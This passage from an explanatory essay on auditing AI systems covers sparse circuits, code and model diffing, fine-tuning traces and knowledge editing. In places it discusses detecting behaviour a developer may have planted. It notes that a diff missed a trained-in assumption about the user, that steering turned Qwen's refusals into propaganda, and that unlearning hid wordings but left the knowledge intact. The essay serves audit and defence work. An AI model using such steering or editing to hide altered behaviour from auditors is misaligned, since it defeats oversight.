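An auditor who reads the largest connections first could therefore mistake an accident of compression for a rule. Turner and colleagues tried to improve the ranking by estimating how much each connection affects the model's output. They could remove the 70% with the least effect with almost no loss of accuracy, but tens of millions of connections remained, many more than the original model had weights. They suspect that a better ranking would not help much and that researchers need a different set of basic units. Researchers originally developed attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time instead of the whole model, because of the same problem.

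### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network with fewer connections to trace. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons.

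The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of neurons and other small components, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models.

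The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention step uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Apart from the learned numbers, the circuit is about as easy to follow as the lender's rules.

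Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the task. The circuit could do the task alone, and performance collapsed when they removed it and kept the rest of the network. One circuit suggested that a model decided how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Both the circuit and the complete model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. I find this more persuasive than the circuit's size, because the researchers predicted behaviour outside the examples from which they had extracted the circuit.

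In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the work and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, and that the circuits look readable. But he found that the search for a small circuit can also return one that the model doesn't use. Drori searched for a circuit that follows male names with "is" and female names with "when", a nonsensical task that the model had never learned. The search found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task of matching "he" or "she" to a name took about 10 nodes.

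In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. When both people had the same gender, the complete model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong, apparently because they used the second name as a shortcut. An auditor who trusted such a circuit would have an account of the model that was easy to understand but false.

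Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training. He also switched off unused nodes by setting them to zero, whereas the OpenAI researchers set them to their average values. He thinks their method may give more faithful circuits, but even the pronoun task needed around 100 nodes with it.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ordinary models. Keeping the circuits readable was already difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To partly get around these limits, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at each layer. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed which mark the ordinary model produced, although they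 call these results preliminary. Deleting weights from a finished model may not be enough to make it readable. Zhang (2026) did this to image-recognition models in *Sparse but not Simpler* and found no consistent gain in interpretability.

Tracing and circuit extraction also require the researcher to know the behaviour first, because both start from prompts that already produce it. A slice on the lender's decision covers every input, including ones the auditor hasn't thought of, which matters when a developer may have planted something.

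Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined weights one at a time instead of starting from a known behaviour. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They counted a weight as interpretable only if the rule also accounted for at least three quarters of its effect on new text. In the OpenAI sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights in their sample passed reliably, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories. The figures for two ordinary models were 1.5% and 0.4%. The rule for a passing weight describes only when the weight matters, not what it does, and most nonzero weights in the sparse models don't reliably have even such a rule.

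## Comparing two versions

After an auditor has located the lender's rules, the lender might change the program. The auditor's conclusions carry over to the new version only if nothing they depend on has changed. Checking this by comparing the two versions is usually much less work than starting again.

Two versions of a program can differ in text, behaviour or purpose. Renaming the variable r throughout the program changes several lines of text but no decisions, while a manager can change decisions without touching the program's text by raising the limit in the settings file. An auditor can't tell from the text or the behaviour what people wanted a change to achieve. Programmers usually attach a short message saying what each change is for, but even an honest message can describe the effect wrongly. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding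 that between 14.8% and 24.4% of the fixes made after release in major operating systems were themselves incorrect.

### What a line diff guarantees

A diff tool looks for the longest sequence of lines that appears in both versions in the same order. It lists the remaining lines of the old version as deleted and the remaining lines of the new version as added. If the old file has the lines A, B, C, D and the new one has A, C, E, D, the longest shared sequence is A, C, D, so the tool lists B as deleted and E as added. The comparison is quick even for very large files if they are similar. A line that has moved appears as a deletion and an addition, which can make the list longer than necessary. But the list is always complete, because applying it to the old file produces exactly the new file.

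If the text, the build, the data and the environment are all unchanged, the program will treat the same application in the same way. An empty diff establishes only that the text is unchanged, and only for the files that the auditor compared. The other conditions can fail separately:

- A new compiler, or a new option for the old one, can produce different machine instructions from the same source. If these round numbers differently, an applicant very close to the 40% limit might get a different decision.
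- The data can change, as when someone edits the limit in the settings file.
- The environment includes the clock and any outside service that the program consults. R2 looks back 24 months, so the lender might refuse an applicant in May and approve the same applicant in June although nobody has touched the program.

Auditors can compare settings files in the same way as source text, but to check the build they need to rebuild the program. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the resulting files. An auditor who rebuilds such a program can expect an exact match with the file in use. If several independent parties rebuild it, any copy that differs from the rest is suspect, as OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* points out.

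Many programs fail this test for harmless reasons. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* gives the example of a compiled file that contains the time of the build, or the name of the user or directory. Finding out that such a difference is harmless can take real work, so developers have to remove these details before the check is much use. A successful check also connects the compiled program only to the source that the auditor rebuilt, which may not be the source that everyone else has read. (The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 relied partly on a release archive that differed from the public source.)

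### Small diffs and large effects

Suppose R1 says to refuse an application if the repayment "exceeds" 40% of income, and someone changes the word to "reaches". In the program, the diff is a single character:

```
- if r > limit * i:   decision = "refuse"
+ if r >= limit * i:  decision = "refuse"
```

The change affects only applicants at exactly 40%, such as someone with an income of 8 and a repayment of 3.2. Few applicants would hit that figure by chance, but if the lender's website shows people the largest loan they can have, many will ask for exactly that amount, and the new version will refuse them all. The diff shows the auditor which applicants are affected, but not how many there are.

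Suppose the rule stays the same, but a programmer edits another file so that the program reads yearly income instead of monthly, while repayments stay monthly. For an applicant who earns 8 a month, the program now uses an income of 96, so the 40% limit on their monthly repayment becomes 38.4. R1 will refuse only people whose monthly repayment is more than 4.8 times their monthly income, so nearly everyone it used to refuse will pass. If the programmer had switched the repayments to yearly figures instead, R1 would refuse anyone who repays more than about 3.3% of their income, which is nearly every borrower.

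| Change | Diff of the file with the rules | Applicants whose decision can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rename r | Every line that uses r | None |
| "Exceeds" becomes "reaches" | One line | Those at exactly 40% |
| Limit rises from 40% to 45% in the settings | Empty | Those above 40% and up to 45% |
| Income becomes yearly in another file | Empty | Nearly everyone R1 refused |

In the last three rows, recent defaulters are an exception, since R2 refuses them whatever R1 does.

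An auditor who compares every file will see the change to yearly income but may not realise that it matters. A forward slice from the changed line will include the lending decision, but it won't show how much the change affects that decision.

### Proving that two versions agree

An auditor can try regression verification to find out exactly which decisions change. Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014), in *Automating Regression Verification*, describe its aim as a formal proof that two versions behave the same on all inputs, behave the same on some inputs, or differ in a precisely stated way. Nobody has to write down what the program should do, and Godlin and Strichman, in *Regression verification*, list this among the reasons the method may be easier than proving a program correct. Because the old version serves as the standard, a fault present in both versions will pass.

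For the change from "exceeds" to "reaches", the auditor would try to prove that the two versions agree on every possible applicant unless r = 0.4i. If d = 1, both versions refuse. If d = 0, the old version refuses when r > 0.4i and the new one when r ≥ 0.4i, and these conditions differ only when r = 0.4i.

Loops and functions that call themselves are harder, because a tool can't go through every number of repetitions one by one. Felsing and colleagues use the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n as an example. The old version computes g(n) = g(n − 1) + n, starting from g(0) = 0. The new version carries a running total s, so that h(n, s) = h(n − 1, s + n) and h(0, s) = s. To prove that the two agree, the tool needs a relation between them that survives each step. Here the relation is

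h(n, s) = g(n) + s.

The relation h(n, s) = g(n) + s holds for n = 0, where both sides equal s. If it holds for n − 1, then h(n, s) = h(n − 1, s + n) = g(n − 1) + n + s = g(n) + s, so it also holds for n. Setting s to 0 gives h(n, 0) = g(n). The tool found this relation by itself in about three seconds, without deriving the formula n(n + 1)/2, which both functions compute. This is why the effort depends mainly on how much the two versions differ, and much less on their size.

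Using the better of the two solvers they tried, Felsing and colleagues proved equivalence for 20 of the 23 equivalent pairs and found a genuine counterexample for each of the nine pairs that differed. But the programs handled only whole numbers, and each pair had between 16 and 53 lines in total. The researchers expect the method to struggle when a programmer replaces an entire algorithm, such as one way of sorting a list with another. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent.

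Charalambous and colleagues make the task easier by proving agreement only on the results that the rest of the program uses. In their example, a function is meant to shrink a box, but the old version does not reduce the height and the new version does. This fix should not affect another function that uses only the width, but a proof that the two versions are identical would fail. A language model therefore proposes a contract, a short statement of what the old function guarantees, such as "the new width is the old width minus 2". A verifier checks the contract against the old code and rejects it if it is wrong. It then checks whether the new code agrees with the contract on the width.

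The researchers tested their tool on 272 pairs of C programs. Without contracts, it reached a verdict on 70 and ran out of time or hit an error on the rest. It never declared two programs equivalent when they were not. It flagged 14 pairs as different that the collection labels as equivalent, but the researchers traced nine such cases to wrong labels. Contracts raised the number of verdicts to between 102 and 106, depending on the language model, but most of the additional verdicts were false alarms. One pair passed even though its versions differ on inputs for which the old version never finishes, because the researchers' definition of equivalence ignores such inputs. The definition also ignores changes that make the new version run forever, which an auditor would want to know about.

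An auditor could not yet rely on this tool for a large program. But it returns no verdict on functions it can't compare conclusively, so the auditor knows which ones a person still needs to read.

### Subtracting one network from another

If two networks have the same architecture, an auditor can subtract the old weights from the new ones to get a list of changes as complete as a line diff of code. But the list may contain billions of small numbers, and the size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect.

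The number of weights that differ between two versions of a network does not show how much their decisions differ. In the lender's small network, the first two ReLU units respond to income and repayment. If someone swaps these units, along with the weights attached to them, six of the twenty numbers in the file change but every decision stays the same. If someone changes the last output weight from −10 to 10, only one number changes, but the network will approve almost every recent defaulter. An auditor can see the effects of such changes in a network with four labelled terms, but not in a language model.

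Researchers therefore compare the activity that the weights produce, which they call model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, present it as a counterpart to the way software developers review changes to code. A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a small network that describes the activity of two models using one dictionary of features. It works like this:

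1. The researchers run the same text through models A and B and save the activity at a chosen layer of each.
2. The crosscoder turns each pair of activity records into a long list of feature strengths and sets nearly all of them to zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken allowed 200 active features out of 131,072.
3. Each feature has one direction for model A and another for model B. The crosscoder multiplies these directions by the feature strengths and adds them up, to rebuild the activity of each model.
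4. Training adjusts the crosscoder to make the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the original in both models.
5. The researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions. If these are a and b, the ratio a/(a + b) is near 1 for a feature that only A uses, near 0.5 for a shared feature and near 0 for one that only B uses.

They then read the passages in which an exclusive feature is strongest and give the feature a name. To test the name, they add the feature's direction to the model's activity, which is called steering, and watch how the model's answers change.

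The training in step 4 favours shared features, since a shared feature helps to rebuild both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for features that can rebuild only one of the models. In a test on artificial data, where they knew the right answer, this design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but generally produced more false positives. They consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, because an auditor can check a false positive but not a concept that the method missed.

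Earlier published work had used crosscoders only to compare a model with a further-trained version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken used them to compare models with different architectures. In comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when they strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they steered the other way. In Llama they found a feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, they unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

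To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a separate linear map from that model's activity to the other's. They used the map to translate the feature, then steered each model with its own version. A language model rated the similarity of the results from 1 to 5. All the main features got the lowest rating, so even a direct translation failed to reproduce their effect. This doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept, since Llama, for example, may contain detailed information about the Chinese Communist Party but represent it differently.

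Across repeated training runs, the party feature appeared every time, but the one for American exceptionalism and some narrower features about China appeared only in some runs. Most of the features that the crosscoder marked as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore call the method "a first step for discovery" that needs rigorous validation by other means. They also report that in preliminary experiments it could perform poorly when comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself, the comparison that an auditor of successive versions most often needs.

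### Comparing the answers

An auditor could also compare what the two models write, without examining their internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two ways of doing this on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers group these into general claims, such as "model A gives shorter answers". The other method, which is feature-based, passes the answers through a third model and records which of that model's features are active more often for A's answers than for B's. It does not use the internals of A or B, so the comparison does not test crosscoders.

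The claims were checked on 500 new prompts. A claim's frequency is the share of answer pairs in which a language model, acting as judge, finds the behaviour at all. Its accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the model predicted to show the behaviour more strongly does so. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the claim that it gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% (17 of 500 pairs) and an accuracy of 100%.

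The two methods performed about equally well overall. Both averaged more than 87% accuracy on two models that researchers had altered by further training. On two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method averaged 63.4% and the feature-based one 72.3%. The simpler method described behaviour at a more useful level. For example, the researchers counted tables in 0.7% of the older Gemini release's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's. For this change, the simpler method produced a claim about tables that organise information, while the feature-based method produced one about pipe and hyphen characters.

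Both methods failed on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. The model showed this assumption when Kempf and colleagues asked it what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. Even on those 57, the model showed the assumption no more often than the original model did. Both methods listed other real differences, such as shorter answers, but an auditor reading either list would have had no hint that the important one was missing. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption. They also acknowledge that their scores don't measure the differences a method misses.

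### Traces of narrow training

Looking inside the models works very well when one of them has been trained further (fine-tuned) on a single narrow subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the old activity from the new and averaged the differences across the texts. They translated these averages into words and also used the averages to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model that was trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary", and steering made it write about baking when asked for a joke about a physicist.

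The researchers gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. It identified the general subject for 91% of them after at most five exchanges with the models. Without the results, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 exchanges. Subtraction worked here because the researchers applied it to activity rather than weights, and because the training had pushed the activity in much the same direction on every text.

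Minder and colleagues regard the traces as a form of overfitting, in which the model becomes biased towards the training subject whatever the input. Mixing even one unrelated text into the training data for every ten on the subject sharply reduced the traces. With equal amounts, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Most new releases involve broad training, so an auditor should not expect such clear results from them. An auditor who identifies the training subject may still miss other changes, since narrow fine-tuning can alter behaviour on unrelated subjects.

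### When the list is empty

An auditor can also compare two files of weights byte by byte. If the files are identical and nothing else in the product has changed, the network computes the same function as before.

Code has the advantage when the files differ, because the auditor gets a complete list of changes that people can read, and can sometimes prove that the changes affect only a stated set of applicants. For a large network, subtracting one version's weights from the other's gives a complete list of changes, but nobody can read it. A model diff gives a readable list, but only of the changes the search happened to find. If it finds nothing, that may mean that nothing important changed, or that the prompts never brought the change out. An auditor who reports such a result should also report which prompts, layers and training runs the search covered.

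## Changing one belief

An auditor may change one of a system's beliefs as an experiment. A developer who claims to have fixed a mistake should also be able to show that the fix worked. A "belief" here is any rule or fact that a system's answers depend on, whether or not the system has a mind.

Suppose a ministry moves from Bonn to Berlin, and somebody updates a system that answers questions about the government. The edit succeeds if it meets three conditions:

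- The system answers "Berlin" under every phrasing of the question, including those that use the ministry's abbreviation.
- Answers that follow from the ministry's location change too, such as which state it is in.
- No other answers change.

Researchers call changes in related answers ripple effects, whether or not anyone wanted them.

A system can stop giving an answer without changing the belief behind it. A filter could replace "Bonn" with "Berlin" in any reply about the ministry's location, but the system behind it would still work out the ministry's public holidays from Bonn. Something similar can happen with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods aimed at knowledge useful for biological weapons. The models did badly on the questions developers use to measure the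 unlearning, but substantially better on differently worded questions about the same topics. This suggests that the methods suppress answers to particular wordings more than they remove the underlying knowledge.

### Stored facts and their justifications

Suppose the system is a program that stores facts and rules for deriving more. One rule puts an office in the same state as its city, and another closes the office on that state's public holidays. All Saints' Day, 1 November, is a public holiday in North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that contains Bonn, but not in Berlin, which is its own state. Someone has also typed the ministry's city into a separate list for parcel deliveries.

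Jon Doyle described a way to keep such a store consistent in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). His system records a justification for each derived fact, which lists the facts that support it. (A justification can also require that some other fact be absent, which allows for rules with exceptions.) The system accepts a derived fact as long as at least one of its justifications holds. When an operator withdraws "the ministry is in Bonn" and enters "the ministry is in Berlin", the system follows the justifications outwards from the change:

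| Stored fact | Where it came from | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry is in North Rhine-Westphalia | Derived from "in Bonn" | Withdrawn, replaced by "in the state of Berlin" |
| The ministry closes on 1 November | Derived from "in North Rhine-Westphalia" | Withdrawn |
| Parcels for the ministry go to Bonn | Typed in by hand | Unchanged, and now wrong |

If a staff agreement also closed the ministry on 1 November, the closure would have a second justification and the system would rightly keep it. The parcel entry has no justification linking it to the ministry's location, so the system leaves it unchanged. An auditor can search for "Bonn" to find such copies, but will miss any that contain only a postcode.

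A rule that parcels must go to the office's city would expose the stale copy, because two stored facts would then conflict. Doyle's system responds to a conflict by tracing the justifications back to the assumptions behind it and withdrawing one of them. Logic alone can't determine which assumption it should withdraw.

Suppose the store contains p, "the ministry is in North Rhine-Westphalia", and the rule "if p then q", where q is "the ministry closes on 1 November". If a visitor then finds the ministry open on that day, q must be removed. But q still follows from p and the rule, so one of them must be removed or changed too. Either the ministry isn't in North Rhine-Westphalia or the rule has an exception.

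Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out the standard theory of such choices, known as AGM after their initials, in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). They require, among other things, that giving up q should leave a set of beliefs that doesn't imply q, should add no new beliefs, and should change nothing if q wasn't already believed. A more disputed requirement is that adding q back should restore everything that was lost. To give up q, one finds the largest sets of existing beliefs that don't imply q, selects the best of them, and keeps the beliefs that all the selected sets share. In the example, one of the largest sets keeps p and another keeps the rule. Either choice meets all the requirements, so the preference between them has to come from outside the theory.

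The same choice comes up in practice with a rule discussed in *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), that a person has the same father as their sibling. If an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings and the store gives them different fathers, the system could change either father. Alice may have been adopted by Carol's father, or Carol by Alice's, and the edit doesn't specify which. A program can at least contain an explicit priority, such as "newer entries win", which an auditor can read and dispute.

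### Editing the weights

A network has no stored sentence about the ministry to replace. The best-known way to change one of its beliefs is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng and colleagues presented it together with causal tracing, which turned out to be a poor guide to where to edit. ROME treats one matrix of weights, W, in a feed-forward block as a memory. The matrix turns a list of numbers k, the key, into another list v = Wk, the value. The key represents the subject, here the ministry, and the value represents the information the model retrieves about it.

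The edit has three steps:

1. Run the model on several texts that mention the ministry, record the activity entering W at the last token of the name, and average it to get k.
2. Adjust the output of W by trial and error, using the same kind of optimisation as in training, until the model completes "The ministry is in" with "Berlin". This gives the new value v*.
3. Change W so that it turns k into v*.

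The formula for the last step is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k.

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*, as required. The matrix C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, and dividing by it reduces the change's effect on them. The added part is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers multiplied by a row. This structure may help an auditor, since *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to identify the edited layer.

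In a small example, each key and each value has two numbers. A value's first number is the score for Bonn and its second is the score for Berlin, and the model gives the city with the higher score. W has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0). The ministry that moves has the key (1, 0), so W gives it the value (1, 0) and the model answers Bonn. The new value should be (0, 1), for Berlin. If we leave out C for simplicity, u is (1, 0) and the edit adds the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0) to W, which gives W′ the rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0).

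Two other ministries stay in Bonn. Their values change in proportion to how far their keys overlap with u:

| Ministry | Key | Value before | After the simple edit | After an edit that protects B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which moves | (1, 0) | (1, 0) Bonn | (0, 1) Berlin | (0, 1) Berlin |
| B, which stays | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) Bonn | (0.4, 0.6) Berlin | (1, 0) Bonn |
| C, which stays | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) Bonn | (0.5, 0) Bonn | (1.25, −0.75) Bonn |

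The simple edit also moves ministry B to Berlin, because B's key partly overlaps with A's. The last column uses u = (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to B's key, so B's value stays unchanged. But this edit changes C's value. C still gives the right city, although a question that depended on the exact numbers might get a wrong answer. With only two numbers per key, no edit can move A and leave both B and C unchanged. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which makes more edits possible, but a model also has far more facts that an edit must leave unchanged.

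Later methods build on the same idea. MEMIT collects the keys and desired changes of many facts into two matrices, calculates one combined update, and spreads it over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts the update to directions perpendicular to the keys of facts it should preserve, as in the last column.

Meng and colleagues meant ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and they acknowledge that it edits only one fact at a time, in one direction. Changing a model's answer to "Where is the Space Needle?" doesn't change its answer to "Which landmark is in Seattle?" Changing both takes two edits, whereas in a store of facts one entry answers both questions.

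### What realistic tests found

Published tests of model editing used to report almost perfect results. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the methods worked as well in ordinary use. They took questions from three standard question-answering collections, kept those a model had answered wrongly, edited the right answer into the model one question at a time, and asked again. Six methods averaged 38.5% success when the edited Llama 2 model had to answer normally, compared with about 96% for editing methods under the usual tests.

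Most of the difference came from help that the usual tests give the model. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the edited model starts with "Juan". In ordinary use, it would continue from "Juan" and probably give the wrong name. The usual tests use a method called teacher forcing, which marks the first token wrong but replaces it with the correct one before the model writes the next, so the model may still get most of the marks. These tests also stop the model once its answer is as long as the right one, so they miss any errors it would have made afterwards.

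Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of help on Llama 3, using 3,000 of the questions. The percentages below show how ROME, MEMIT and WISE performed as the test became more realistic. WISE, unlike the other two, keeps its edits in an extra memory module.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| With instructions before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
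| And the model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| And a language model judges the whole answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| And the model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by 8 points, and letting the model generate its own stopping point lowered it by 23. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. Another correctly answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st" but added that it ends at noon on April 2nd. Some of these failures are arguably in writing rather than belief, but an auditor would still count them against the edit, because the model could finish its sentences before it was edited.

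ROME on Llama 3 had the best single-edit score on the full set of new questions, 69.1%, but this fell to 57.0% when the researchers rephrased the questions.

Results were much worse after 1,000 edits in a row to the same model. Success averaged about 9% across the methods, and was at most 0.2% for ROME and MEMIT. FT-M, a restricted form of ordinary further training, did best at 40.5%, but it scored only about 9% on unrelated questions. GRACE left unrelated answers intact, but fewer than 3% of its edits worked. An auditor who makes one edit as an experiment can avoid this decline by reloading the original weights afterwards, but a developer who keeps correcting the same model can't.

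Newer methods work better over many edits. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) limits the key and the new value to the directions that matter most for the fact being edited. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3, made in batches of 100, the model gave the new answer 99.7% of the time, and 90.3% of the time when the question was rephrased. It still gave the old answer for 74.2% of the neighbouring facts that should not have changed, compared with 31.0% for AlphaEdit. After 5,000 edits, SUIT's figure for neighbouring facts fell to 19.5%.

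These scores are stricter than the old ones in one respect, since every token of the new answer must be the model's first choice. Teacher forcing can't inflate them, because a single wrong token counts as failure. But the test still cuts off the output at the length of the right answer, and Yang and colleagues found that this cutoff was the largest source of inflation for ROME and MEMIT. The 99.7% therefore can't be compared with their 38.5%, and SUIT's effect may be considerably weaker when the model's own output determines where the answer ends.

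### Ripple effects

A model that answers "Berlin" to the edited question may still act as though the ministry were in Bonn. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test for this. It has six criteria. Park and colleagues applied it to 100 single edits of facts about well-known people and things, with these percentages of correct answers:

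| Criterion | What it would mean for the ministry | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | A list of Berlin's ministries includes it | 21 | 26 | 19 |
| Compositionality I | The model names the right state for it | 48 | 50 | 26 |
| Compositionality II | The model knows which city the minister works in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject aliasing | The edit holds for its abbreviation | 100 | 100 | 13 |
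| Preservation | Its branch office in Cologne is still there | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Relation specificity | Its founding year is the same | 60 | 50 | 22 |

The two better methods handle other names for the same thing perfectly but fail at most inferences. A score of exactly zero for every method may reflect the test as well as the edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that the benchmark scores ripple effects only for edits that worked in the first place. In that paper's runs of 100 edits, this left from 18 to 99 to score, so the rows may compare methods that were tested on different facts.

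Cohen and colleagues got their best results by stating the new fact in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged. An auditor who receives the whole product can read such an edit like any other text, and deleting that text undoes the edit.

Another remedy is to work out the consequences outside the model and edit them in as well. Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata, a large public store of facts, for rules that often hold, such as people having the nationality of the country where they were born. They had the language model judge which rules hold generally, then used the accepted ones to generate further edits. When MEMIT made all the edits together, its score for logical generalization on Llama 3 rose from 18.6% to 58.7%, while the success of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%.

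This is much like truth maintenance, with the rules outside the network and the results stored in its weights. But the network stores no justifications for those results, so if the ministry later moved back, someone would have to remember which other facts to change. A rule that is only usually true also introduces errors into the weights for its exceptions, such as people born abroad.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both the wanted and unwanted effects of edits in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. For each edit, they listed related facts that should change and others that should stay the same. Five methods, applied to the older model GPT-J, made 62.5% of the changes that should have followed, but the model's answers also went from right to wrong on 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

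The researchers trace part of the damage to overlapping keys, as with ministry B. They prove a limit on how large a change can be without disturbing a neighbouring fact, and the limit shrinks as the two keys overlap more. Their own method plans the values for all the related facts together and makes smaller changes where the overlap is high. It cancels the edit if the planned values don't produce the intended answers, which happened for 3.7% of requests in the main Llama 3 experiment. On Llama 3 it scored 72.1% for logical generalization and 72.4% for relation specificity, against 63.1% and 58.7% for the best competing methods. Every method in this comparison received the related facts as extra edits, so the scores measure how well it stores consequences that had already been derived using rules. The cancellations are also useful to an auditor because they make those failures visible.

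Without a list of dependencies, an auditor has to guess where else an edit may have done damage. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make that guess before editing. The researchers record the activity that each of two facts produces at one middle layer and measure how similar the two patterns are. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between this similarity and how much editing one fact disturbed the other was between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. The two facts can be about different subjects, such as politics and music. The researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of disturbance, which tends to raise such a correlation, but an auditor could still use the measure to decide which answers to check first.

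Distance in meaning is a rougher guide to what unlearning damages. Using 352,961 questions generated from Wikipedia articles, Rinberg and colleagues found that all eight unlearning methods did the most damage to topics close to the target and generally less to distant ones. Earlier tests of general knowledge had shown only minimal losses because most of their questions were far from the target. For the two methods that the researchers tried on several models, the pattern of damage was nearly the same across models.

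### What a correct edit would be

All these tests assume that someone knows which answers should change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is often unclear. It lists 12 open problems about how to define the task, how to build test data, and whether language models have editable beliefs at all. Its standard is a rational Bayesian agent, which holds each belief with some probability and revises all the probabilities together when new evidence arrives.

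By that standard, the right response to "the ministry is now in Berlin" depends on everything else the model believes. The staff may all have moved, or some may have stayed in a second office. Several German ministries kept their main offices in Bonn after the government moved to Berlin in 1999. A Bayesian agent would weigh these possibilities using what it already knew, so two agents could respond differently to the same edit and both be right. Dong and colleagues found a version of this problem in RippleEdits. If an edit says that someone studied at a certain university, the model may be asked which city they studied in. It will fail if it has the wrong city for the university, even if it draws the correct inference from the edit.

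Hase and colleagues also ask when a language model is like a rational agent, and when it is more like a database or a simulator of many agents. A model trained on decades of text can name the capital as "Bonn" when it continues a West German newspaper report from 1985, and as "Berlin" when it continues a current guidebook to Germany. Both would be correct. An edit that made the model write "Berlin" in the 1985 report would damage the model, although a test of the new fact would count the edit as a success.

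Much of this also applies to stored facts. A clerk who enters "Berlin" has the same doubt about the second office, and overwriting "Bonn" loses the history unless the store keeps dates. The rule about public holidays assumes that staff work where the ministry has its address, and the truth maintenance system will apply it even if they don't. But the programmers had to write these assumptions down as rules, dates and priorities, so an auditor can list the answers that should change under those rules and separately question whether the rules are right.

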